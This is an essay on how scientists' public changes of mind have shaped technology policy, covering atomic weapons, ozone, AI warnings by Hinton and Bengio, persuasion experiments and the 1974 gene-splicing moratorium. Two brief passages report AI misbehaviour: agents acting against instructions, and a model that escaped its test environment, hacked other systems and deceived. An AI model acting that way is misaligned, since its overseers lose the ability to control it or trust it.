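# How scientists' public changes of mind have affected technology policy

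## What counts as a public reversal, and how its influence can be judged

Scientists who help create a technology sometimes announce, years later, that they misjudged its dangers. The physicist Leo Szilard urged the United States to begin atomic research in 1939 and in July 1945 drafted a petition to restrain the bomb's use against Japan. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and began warning that AI might escape human control. In 2024 a group of biologists, including several who had been working towards mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should build these cells, which are made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. Supporters often credit such announcements with the rules and treaties that followed, and they are sometimes right, but new measurements, elections and commercial pressures were usually at work in the same years,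 and any of these might explain the policy just as well.

A public reversal is an expert's public statement that they have abandoned an earlier position on a technology's risks or on what should be done about them. The expert may come to think the technology more dangerous (a reversal toward warning) or less dangerous (a reversal toward reassurance). Reversals toward reassurance get less attention, but they can undo the effects of an earlier warning. In 1974 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss wanted strict limits on gene-splicing, but in 1977 he wrote to the director of the US National Institutes of Health that such work in the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* posed no danger.

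Making a position more specific is different from reversing it. In October 2026 Hinton told an interviewer that AI companies should have to prove their most advanced products safe before release, as drug companies do, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation. He was adding a remedy to a warning he was already giving, without retracting anything.

Four cases from the history of the ozone layer and the atomic bomb show the limits of the definition. In 1974 the chemist Sherwood Rowland, with Mario Molina, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy atmospheric ozone. Rowland had no earlier position to reverse. According to Jacobsen's *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion*, a conference talk made him curious about where the gases ended up, and what he then discovered led to the warning.

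In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat describes a change of mind that was not public. He left the atomic bomb project in December 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. The intelligence chief forbade him to say why he left, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

James Lovelock's instruments first showed CFCs building up in the air. Spencer Weart quotes him in *The Discovery of Global Warming* as saying in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". Lovelock's later measurements supported the ozone theory, but his change of mind counts as a public reversal only from when he publicly took the remark back.

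DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, defended them for more than a decade and then announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. DuPont belongs among the cases only as a comparison, because a company is not an expert.

### From a statement to an enforced policy

For a scientist's statement to lead to a working policy, people must notice it, it must reach officials with power over the technology, those officials must decide to act, and somebody must enforce their decision. The same four steps apply to research funding, except that the last one is paying out the money and checking what it buys. Because the chances multiply, a statement with a 50% chance at each step would have only a one in sixteen chance of leading to a working policy.

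Secrecy is the most direct obstacle to a reversal being noticed, as Rotblat found. Even a public reversal may look like one more opinion if reporters don't know that the speaker once held the opposite view. Attention also has to last until somebody is ready to make a decision. American interest in the ozone layer faded once manufacturers had taken CFCs out of spray cans, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) concludes that by then the industry hardly needed its new lobbying group to hold off further rules.

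A week of headlines does not automatically put a problem on officials' agenda, meaning the problems they are paying serious attention to at a given time. The message may not reach them in time, as when Szilard's petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. It may also reach only people who were already worried. Huxiu reported that after a closed briefing for US senators in 2026, Hinton said he felt slightly more optimistic, but added that the senators who chose to come cared more about AI risk than Congress as a whole. Even a direct hearing does not bind anyone to act. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton, had about as direct a hearing as a scientist can get in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted dangerously and against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security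 Council*).

Officials who pay attention to a reversal may still do nothing. A counter-expert, an expert of comparable standing who publicly disputes the reversal, gives them a respectable reason to wait. The agency that is listening may have no legal power over the work. And if the speaker doesn't propose who should do what, by when, and how others would check, officials have to devise the policy themselves. Governments can also respond with money instead of rules, which is a policy outcome too, but a rather different one from limiting what companies may build. Canada and Germany, for example, have put CAN$300 million into LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

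The last stage is enforcement, where a decision can fail even if nobody repeals it. Inspectors may lack access, or the work may move somewhere the rule does not cover. The 1976 US guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) were binding for laboratories with federal grants but voluntary for private companies. Treaties are harder to enforce because each government wants a way to catch the others cheating. Researchers can sometimes shorten the whole process by declaring a moratorium, a temporary halt to a kind of work, and observing it themselves. Colleagues, journals and funders then enforce it for as long as they are willing.

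### How to tell whether a reversal mattered

Political scientists call the relevant method process tracing. It involves following a single case closely and looking for evidence that distinguishes between possible explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, insists that researchers describe a case before they discuss causes. His example is Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945. Before she could credit a "nuclear taboo", she had to establish that people had recoiled from Hiroshima and how widespread the reaction was. For a public reversal, the equivalent is to check that the expert really held the earlier view and to establish when they dropped it.

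Judging a reversal's influence depends on dating it correctly. DuPont's announcement of March 1988 cannot explain the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, because governments had signed it the previous September. The company's less famous decision to support international limits, which it made public in September 1986, could explain it. But looking only at 1986 may miss the later announcement's effect on the timetable.

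Coming first proves little by itself, of course. Collier sorts evidence by two questions: must the hypothesis pass this test to survive, and would passing be enough to confirm it? A "hoop" test is one that the hypothesis must pass, though passing does not confirm it. A "smoking gun" confirms the hypothesis when it turns up, but its absence does only modest damage. Some evidence is a mere "straw in the wind", which shifts the balance slightly either way, and a very rare piece is "doubly decisive", confirming one explanation and eliminating its rivals. Collier warns against taking the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends later work by Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs that treats them as points on a continuous scale. The arithmetic behind that scale is Bayes's rule:

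odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | R)

Here H is the hypothesis that the reversal influenced the decision, R is the hypothesis that the decision had other causes, and E is the piece of evidence. The numbers that follow are invented, but they show why some records are much stronger evidence than others.

Checking whether an official knew of a statement beforehand is a hoop test of its influence on her, meaning that failing the test weakens the case for influence much more than passing strengthens it. Suppose the probability that she knew is 0.99 if the statement influenced her and 0.6 if it did not. Proof that she knew then multiplies the odds of influence by only 1.65, while proof that she did not know divides them by 40.

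Suppose a historian finds a confidential memo, written before the decision, that cites the scientist's statement as the reason for it. Such memos are uncommon even when the statement influenced the decision (say a probability of 0.3) and very uncommon when it did not (say 0.02). With these numbers, finding a memo multiplies the odds that the statement had influence by 15, while failing to find one lowers them by less than a third.

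A speech in which the official praises the scientist is weak evidence that the reversal influenced the policy, because politicians like to quote famous names in support of what they have already decided. If the probability of such a speech is 0.6 when the reversal had influence and 0.3 when it did not, the speech only doubles the odds that it did.

The best evidence is in minutes, memos and early drafts, particularly drafts that repeat the scientist's unusual wording. Public explanations still have some value, especially when they credit something other than the reversal. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, called for going beyond the Montreal Protocol, citing a new scientific report on ozone loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Scientists' own recollections call for more caution. In *Significant scientific contributions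 by James Lovelock*, Lovelock describes his CFC data as crucial to the ozone theory but leaves out his 1973 remark.

Thomas's explanation is a rival explanation, a cause other than the reversal that could account for the same policy change. Commercial motive is another. DuPont's managers said that science alone had driven their decision in 1988. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that CFCs had become only marginally profitable and that international limits were likely to create a market for more expensive substitutes. Both accounts could be partly true. The evidence could have persuaded the company's scientists, while the prospect of profit could have made it easier for directors to agree. Collier, drawing on work by Sherry Zaks, notes that rival explanations do not always exclude one another.

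Whether a reversal caused a policy is often too broad a question. A reversal might have brought a rule forward by two years, supplied one of its clauses, or made it respectable for a minister to support something officials had already drafted. These are all forms of influence, and each would leave different traces in the record.

### Why famous successes mislead

Tracing a single case cannot show what reversals usually do. That requires comparing several cases, and the well-known ones are tempting choices, but they are mostly those that seem to have worked.

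Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly studying only successful cases can mislead. Scholars of economic development had studied a handful of fast-growing countries, including South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, and noticed that all of them kept labour unions weak. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. Geddes scored developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across a much wider sample it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but the scholars had not studied those countries. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since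 other factors might have hidden a real effect, but she argued that evidence from the successful countries alone could not establish it.

The same mistake is easy to make with scientists. Fame does not distinguish the reversals that preceded a treaty or a set of guidelines from those that did not, but someone who studied only the successful ones would find distinguished speakers and plenty of press coverage, and might credit the results to these. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was distinguished when he publicly refused in 1947 to help with missile research. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, drew wide attention with his 1976 book against handing human judgement to computers. So did Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, with an essay in 2000 on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. It is hard to name a regulation that any of them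 produced.

Adding failures helps but does not solve the problem. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that scholars often disagree about the proper frame of comparison. Here the frame would be every public reversal by an expert on a technology, and nobody has a list of those. Warnings that change nothing tend to leave thin records. For example, an online history from the American Institute of Physics sums up the effect of researchers' warnings about methane by saying that they "had little impact on policy". Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy are available for comparison because people noticed them. Every case in the table below therefore passed the first of the four steps, so comparing them can reveal much more about why officials act than about why the public listens.

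The last column of the table gives only what came next and leaves open whether the reversal caused it.

| Date | Who | Earlier work or position | Direction | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Urged the US to begin atomic research | Toward warning | Atomic bombing of Japan |
| 1947 | Norbert Wiener, mathematician | Wartime research on aiming anti-aircraft guns | Toward warning | No known rule |
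| 1958 | Andrei Sakharov, Soviet physicist | Designed hydrogen bombs | Toward warning | Partial test ban, 1963 |
| 1974 | Paul Berg and ten colleagues, mostly molecular biologists | Several had developed or planned gene-splicing experiments | Toward warning | Moratorium, then US guidelines |
| 1976 | Joseph Weizenbaum, computer scientist | Wrote the chatbot ELIZA | Toward warning | No known rule |
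| 1977 | Roy Curtiss, microbiologist | Wanted strict limits on gene-splicing | Toward reassurance | Federal DNA bills failed |
| 1986 and 1988 | DuPont (a company, for comparison) | Defended CFCs | Toward warning | Treaty, then phase-out |
| 2000 | Bill Joy, software engineer | Co-founded Sun Microsystems | Toward warning | No known rule |
| 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | Pioneered neural networks | Toward warning | Still open |
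| 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | Pioneered neural networks | Toward warning | Public money for LawZero |
| 2024 | Biologists working towards mirror-image cells | Hoped to build such cells | Toward warning | Some stopped their own work |

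## Why an expert's change of mind can persuade

Someone who has spent decades building a technology has money, reputation, friendships and the value of their work tied up in it. If they announce that the technology is dangerous, they are making a statement against interest, meaning that they lose at least one of these things by making it. A campaigner who has always opposed the technology loses nothing by giving the same warning, and may win approval for it. Listeners tend to find the builder more convincing, and up to a point they are right.

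A listener can use Bayes's rule to work out how much an expert's statement should change their estimate of a danger. The listener multiplies their prior odds that the danger is real by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the expert would make the statement if the danger is real divided by the probability that the expert would make it if the danger is not real.

Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a committed builder would publicly reverse position with probability 0.30 if the danger is real and 0.03 if it is not. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) A reversal is then 10 times as likely if the danger is real, so it moves the odds to 10 to 9, and the listener should now put the chance of danger at about 53%.

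Now suppose a lifelong critic would warn with probability 0.90 if the danger is real and 0.80 if it is not. The ratio is only 1.125, so the critic's warning raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 11%. The critic may be sincere, but the listener learns almost nothing because the warning was likely either way.

The same reasoning applies if the critic unexpectedly declares the technology safe. If she would do that with probability 0.10 when it is safe and 0.01 when it is dangerous, the listener's estimate of the chance of danger should fall from 10% to about 1%. A builder's silence is also weak evidence of safety. With the numbers above, 70% of builders would keep quiet about a real danger and 97% would keep quiet if there were none, so silence should lower the estimate from 10% to about 7%.

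The personal risk of speaking out affects how much a reversal proves only by changing the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the builder's employer starts suing people who speak out, and this halves both probabilities, to 0.15 and 0.015. Reversals become rarer, but the ratio is still 10, so each one is as strong a piece of evidence as before. The risk strengthens the evidence only if it deters the mildly worried more than it deters people with strong evidence. That seems likely in most cases, though some people will give up a career for a conviction that has little to do with evidence. A sacrifice is also better evidence that a speaker is sincere than that they are right, because a builder who has misread reassuring test results might resign with as much courage as one who has seen alarming results.

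### When one reversal is weak evidence

The 53% figure is correct only if the listener picked the expert before knowing what the expert would say. People usually hear about an expert because the expert has reversed position, and this changes the calculation a great deal.

Suppose 1,000 experts worked on the technology and each decides independently. If the technology is safe, about 30 of them (3%) will reverse anyway, and the chance that nobody reverses is less than one in a trillion. So the news that somebody has reversed, with no news about the other 999, should leave the listener's estimate at 10%. Newspapers could report 30 reversals and the technology might still be safe.

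The share of experts who reverse is far more informative. With these numbers, the listener should expect about 300 reversals if the danger is real and 30 if it is not. More than about 124 should increase the listener's worry, and fewer should reduce it. Even a small random sample is more useful than a famous expert's reversal. If the listener questions ten randomly chosen experts and one has reversed, the listener's 10% estimate of the danger should fall below 6%, because the other nine have not changed their minds. If two have reversed, it should rise to 45%.

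Nobody can work out this share for AI without a full list of reversals. Surveys of opinion are a poor substitute because the answers depend so much on the question, and neither of the two surveys cited here counted people who had changed their minds. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Their answers looked very different from the headlines about extinction, but a researcher can name some other worry and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that more than three-quarters of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

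Several reversals should move a listener more than a single reversal only to the extent that the experts had different evidence. If the listener picked two builders in advance and they reached their conclusions separately, each reversal would multiply the odds by 10, and together they would raise the listener's probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 92%. If the builders instead read the same test results and discussed them, the second might follow the first with probability 0.80 if the danger is real and 0.50 if it is not. The second reversal would then multiply the odds by only 1.6, and the two together would raise the probability from 10% to 64%. Hinton and Bengio, who both reversed in 2023 and could see much the same evidence, are probably closer to the second case.

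Reversals can also bring rewards, which weaken them as evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". It drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Coxon gave up a job, and the size of the audience is no evidence that he wanted one. But other researchers now know that a resignation can bring more attention than a career of publishing careful papers. If the prospect of attention raises a builder's probability of reversing to 0.40 when the danger is real and 0.15 when it is not, the ratio of those probabilities drops from 10 to about 2.7. A reversal then raises a 10% estimate that the danger is real to only about 23%.

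### The Mark Lynas experiment

People don't calculate likelihood ratios when an expert reverses position, so experiments are needed to learn how they respond. The most relevant experiment used a real convert, Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops and then told the Oxford Farming Conference in 2013 that he had been wrong. The speech drew both praise and criticism (Genetic Literacy Project, *Lynas is planting “seeds of change” in the GM debate*, 2013).

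In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) examined whether speakers who have changed their minds persuade people because they seem more trustworthy or because their arguments seem stronger. Older research favoured trust. Political scientists had found that politicians who criticise their own party seem more credible than those who defend it. In an experiment, Dutton (1973) found that audiences trusted "maverick" speakers, who had abandoned a comfortable position, more than speakers who gave their organisation's official line. The mavericks also changed more opinions.

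*The convert as a credible communicator* (Levine and Valle, 1975) compared a former alcoholic with a lifelong teetotaller, a pairing much like the builder and the critic. Both gave the same message against alcohol, and participants rated the former alcoholic and his message more favourably. Ratings were higher still when he spoke in the first person, and when his past drinking had been extreme. But a former alcoholic knows more about alcoholism than a teetotaller, so participants may have been responding to his experience as much as to his change of mind.

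Reich and Tormala (2013) found that changing one's stated opinion could make a speaker more persuasive, but only when the speaker gave strong arguments. Listeners then assumed that the speaker had thought harder or learned something new. When the arguments were weak, listeners drew less flattering conclusions, and the advantage shrank or reversed. The advantage also depended on listeners already trusting the speaker. *The upside of evaluative inconsistency*, a dissertation on the same effect, lists medical decisions, university policy and consumer choices among its settings, none of which closely resembles the regulation of a new technology.

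In spring 2017, Lyons and colleagues showed each of 727 US adults one of three clips from Lynas's speech. In the first (90 seconds), he argued that GM crops need less insecticide, that they have brought billions of dollars to farmers in developing countries, that farmers want them enough to pirate them, and that they are safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the second (83 seconds), he listed his old beliefs on these points, called them myths and gave his new ones. The third (195 seconds) added his account of how he changed his mind. He said he had relied on science when campaigning about climate change, realised that his campaign against GM crops was anti-scientific, and went back to read the research.

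Participants then answered five questions, including whether they would be comfortable eating GM crops and whether they would support a ban. The researchers combined the answers into an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 0.75. Participants also rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his arguments on seven-point scales.

Both conversion clips raised ratings of argument strength by about 0.28 points compared with the plain advocacy clip. Each extra point of argument strength went with an attitude about 0.53 higher, so the clips' effect on attitude through argument strength was 0.28 × 0.53, or about 0.15 (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.26). This is a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation. The shorter conversion clip raised credibility ratings by 0.02 points and the longer one by 0.13, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. The effect on attitude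 through credibility was only about 0.01. These estimates come from the 597 participants in the main analysis.

The overall effect was probably smaller than 0.15. Among people who rated the arguments the same, those who had seen a conversion clip were slightly less favourable to GM crops than those who had seen plain advocacy, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Adding up the coefficients gives an overall gain of about 0.08 for the shorter conversion clip and 0.13 for the longer one. The paper's main tables report tests of the separate routes, not of these totals.

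The finding about credibility is the stronger of the two because participants were assigned to clips at random. However, 54% of the people who saw the plain advocacy clip also thought that Lynas had changed his mind, compared with just over 90% in the other groups, which would have made any difference in trust harder to detect. The finding about argument strength is less certain because participants gave their attitudes before they rated the arguments. Some may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked GM crops. One item had participants say whether an argument had helped them feel confident about GM crops, which is very close to stating their attitude again.

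A simpler explanation could also account for the whole result. The conversion clips raised common objections and answered them, while the advocacy clip did not. Earlier research had found that answering objections makes a message more persuasive, and a speaker who had never opposed GM crops could have answered the same ones. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a fourth clip in which Lynas answered the objections without admitting that he had once shared them.

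Only 8% of the participants said they knew a lot about genetic modification, and fewer than one in five thought the issue very important. Lyons said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?* that the study had made him more optimistic about changing minds on issues that have not become dominated by ideology. People with firm views may be much harder to persuade. Pham and Mandel (2019) found that weak opponents of GM food tended to accept messages in its favour, while strong opponents reacted against them, even when told the food was safe.

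Lynas is also a writer and activist, not a scientist who helped create the technology, and he became less worried about it. Viewers need little training to judge whether farmers would bother to pirate a useless seed. Arguments about nuclear fallout or the inner workings of an AI system are harder to assess, and an audience that cannot follow them might rely more on its trust in the speaker. If so, credibility could matter more when a physicist or computer scientist changes position than it did for Lynas.

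### Vaccines and unexpected endorsers

Experiments on COVID-19 vaccines suggest that trust matters more for some listeners than for others. In *Facing the Strain*, Conlin, Baker and colleagues compared conversion messages with one-sided messages just before the vaccines became widely available. The University of Kansas' *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations* describes the convert as an ordinary person called Jamie, who had doubts until a brother-in-law, a physician, offered reassurance. Among very hesitant participants, Jamie's story improved attitudes and intentions to get vaccinated, and the credibility of the source accounted for the effect on attitudes. Among less hesitant participants, the effect instead depended on how much they argued back against the message.

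A later experiment by Conlin and other colleagues, on unvaccinated adults, found a longer chain of effects. Participants first saw the convert as similar to themselves, then judged the argument stronger, then became more favourable to the vaccine and finally less resistant to having it. University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations* quotes Conlin's advice that a convert's former beliefs should overlap with the audience's present ones. This is a problem for a repentant scientist addressing the public, because most people never shared the scientist's old enthusiasm. By the same logic, the scientist's best audience may be colleagues who still hold the view he or she has given up.

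Few experiments have used an expert as the wavering messenger. In *Does it matter who addresses whom in vaccination promotion campaign?*, Cvjetkovic, Jeremic-Stojkovic and colleagues (2022) showed 172 adults in the Western Balkans a message from either a physician or an ordinary person, who was either hesitant or determined about the vaccine. Unvaccinated participants rated the hesitant physician as the most expert, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. With only about 43 people for each message, the experiment could have missed a real effect.

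Some evidence suggests that the messenger's identity can matter very little. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they thought they were talking to a machine. That fits the Lynas experiment's emphasis on argument strength, although a conversation that answers a person's own objections is very different from a speech.

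*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) measured what people did, whereas the studies above measured what they thought or intended. In October 2021 the researchers spent just under $100,000 on YouTube adverts that showed Donald Trump recommending COVID-19 vaccines on Fox News. They ran the adverts in counties chosen at random from areas with low vaccination rates. Trump had not reversed his position, but he was an unexpected endorser because many of his supporters distrusted the vaccines and he had done little to publicise his support for them since leaving office.

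The researchers estimated that the adverts led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or 104,036 across the 1,014 counties that received them. That is about one for every dollar spent, which would be a very high return. But if the adverts did nothing, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about one time in ten (one-tailed P = 0.097). The result was weaker still when the researchers analysed vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight. The adverts also seemed to work better in counties where Trump's support was below the sample median, so the endorsement may have had the least effect on the people it was designed to reach.

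### Warnings about AI

To test how written warnings affect AI experts, Field randomly assigned each expert one of four passages: one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; one from Bill Joy's 2000 essay; a vivid forecast of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and a magazine article that mentioned no existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had roughly 20 readers, and the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The passages also differed in their arguments and subjects, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of a change of mind. Still, if experts are this hard to persuade, officials will have plenty of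 opposing experts to call on after a prominent reversal.

Newcomers to a subject appear easier to persuade than experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those with little knowledge of the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, so the contrast between newcomers and experts is more interesting than the size of the rise.

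An actual incident may persuade the general public more than a famous name does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August script, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

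The groups were not randomised, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison is only suggestive. The three executives were also still building AI, so their warnings were not reversals. A sceptical listener could easily suspect that a company benefits from describing its product as immensely powerful, in which case the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long. This may be as much because the messages frighten people without offering a remedy as because of who delivers them.

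Persuading people that a danger is real is also different from winning their support for a policy. Climate Advocacy Lab's summary of persuasion tests on climate change found that messages shifted beliefs, such as whether the climate is changing, more easily than they shifted support for regulating carbon. But participants in the Engagious groups supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives who distrusted the general idea of "more regulation" were more receptive when they heard exactly what the government would do.

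## Researchers who stop their own work and ask funders to enforce the halt

Most scientists who warn about a technology have to persuade somebody else to restrain it. Biologists have twice had more control, because they were doing the work themselves and a few public agencies were paying for most of it. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists postponed some of their own gene-splicing experiments and asked colleagues everywhere to do the same. Fifty years later another group gave up the goal of building mirror bacteria and asked funders not to fund anyone who still wanted to try. Both times, new conditions on US research grants followed within two years.

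### Paul Berg's tumour-virus experiment

To join DNA from two organisms, a biologist cuts both samples with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. One such enzyme, EcoRI, makes a staggered cut that leaves a short single strand at the end of each piece. These "sticky" ends pair up whichever organism they came from, and a second enzyme, ligase, seals the join. One of the pieces is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. Once the enlarged ring is inside a bacterium, the cell's descendants inherit it, which clones whatever gene it carries.

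In December 1970, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, began working on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs her plan from interviews and letters. She wanted to learn how the virus causes cancer by copying its genes in the bacterium *E. coli* and then returning them to mammalian cells. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, objected at once because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain carrying SV40 genes might spread a cancer-causing gene from person to person. He contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop.

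Mertz had not seriously considered this risk, and she told Berg that she would drop the project. She already had wider doubts about genetic engineering and thought that society, not scientists, should decide whether such discoveries were beneficial. Berg took longer to persuade because he saw no real danger at first. In October 1971, David Jackson, a researcher in his laboratory, joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species. That winter, after consulting the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Berg suspended the next step. Early in 1972 he assured Pollack that his laboratory would not try to clone SV40 in *E. coli*.

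Mertz meanwhile discovered how easily the sticky ends of DNA cut by EcoRI join, and used them to make SV40 hybrids of her own. When someone at a meeting in August 1972 asked whether she had put the hybrids into bacteria, she said she had sterilised them in an autoclave.

Berg's change of mind was not yet public, and his stopping alone did not hold back the technique for long. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) spliced together plasmids for antibiotic resistance and grew the result in *E. coli*. By October John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had helped them clone DNA from a frog. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after it had worked, and was upset to have lost the race to clone a gene. Yi concludes that Berg had inadvertently given Boyer and Cohen their opening by suspending his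 tumour-virus work.

### The 1974 letter

In January 1973 Berg and others gathered virologists at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the safety of work with tumour viruses. Berg told them that ignoring the hazards would be playing Russian roulette with the public's welfare as well as their own. Francis Black of Yale replied that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. Berg then had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed. The result was awkward for both sides, because the virus had evidently escaped its test tubes but nobody had fallen ill.

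The demand for wider action came from a different meeting, a small specialist Gordon Conference in June 1973, where Boyer announced his and Cohen's result. Several younger scientists took their worries to Maxine Singer, who chaired the conference with Dieter Söll. Singer and Söll wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine, warning that some hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public" and asking for an expert panel. The Academy put Berg in charge of the panel, which met on 17 April 1974.

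In July Berg and ten colleagues published their conclusions as a letter in *Science* and other journals, under the title "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They admitted that they were judging potential risks, with few experimental data to go on, and made four requests:

1. Scientists throughout the world should voluntarily defer two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Type 1 would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strain did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance genes unknown in nature. Type 2 would link DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.
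2. Scientists should think carefully before linking other animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or viruses, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses.
3. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) should immediately consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards, develop ways of limiting the spread of the molecules, and write guidelines for researchers.
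4. Scientists from around the world should meet early in 1975 to review progress and discuss what to do next.

Type 2 covered the experiment that Berg had postponed, and type 1 covered some obvious next steps for Cohen and Boyer, who both signed. The letter had an advantage over Berg's private decision of 1971 because the people best able to overtake a laboratory that stopped were now promising to stop as well. Boyer's laboratory was also a major supplier of EcoRI, and Cohen's had the most useful plasmid, so at this early stage colleagues who ignored the letter would have been going against the people who supplied their materials. By most accounts, laboratories observed the moratorium.

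It is hard to say how much of this depended on Berg's change of mind. The Gordon Conference scientists were reacting to Boyer's news, and the Academy would probably have convened a panel even if Berg had never planned an SV40 experiment. His history probably mattered more to the moratorium itself. He had already postponed his own experiment, to his disadvantage, so colleagues could hardly accuse him of trying to hold back his rivals while his own work went ahead.

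The letter's effect on the government is easier to trace. NIH set up an advisory committee in October 1974, less than three months after the signers asked for one. The committee first met immediately after the international conference the signers had also requested, and it used the conference's conclusions as a starting point for federal rules.

### Asilomar and the idea of containment

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. By then the moratorium had lasted seven months, and the argument had moved from whether to do the experiments to how to do them. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. They wanted to postpone a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for potent toxins.

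These precautions are known as containment, and the plan combined two kinds. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and NIH later defined four levels of it, P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary laboratory where researchers followed good practices, such as not drawing liquid into pipettes by mouth. P2 added restricted access and cabinets for work likely to throw droplets into the air. P3 laboratories also kept their air pressure lower than that of their surroundings, so that air leaked in rather than out. At P4, researchers worked through sealed cabinets in an isolated area, passed through airlocks and showered on leaving.

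Biological containment relies on organisms that are unfit for life outside the laboratory. The British biologist Sydney Brenner championed the idea at Asilomar, and NIH defined three levels of it for *E. coli*. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which already did poorly in the gut. An EK2 strain had extra genetic defects, such as needing a nutrient that is scarce in nature, so that no more than one cell in 100 million would preserve the spliced DNA outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers had to confirm this by tests in animals and people.

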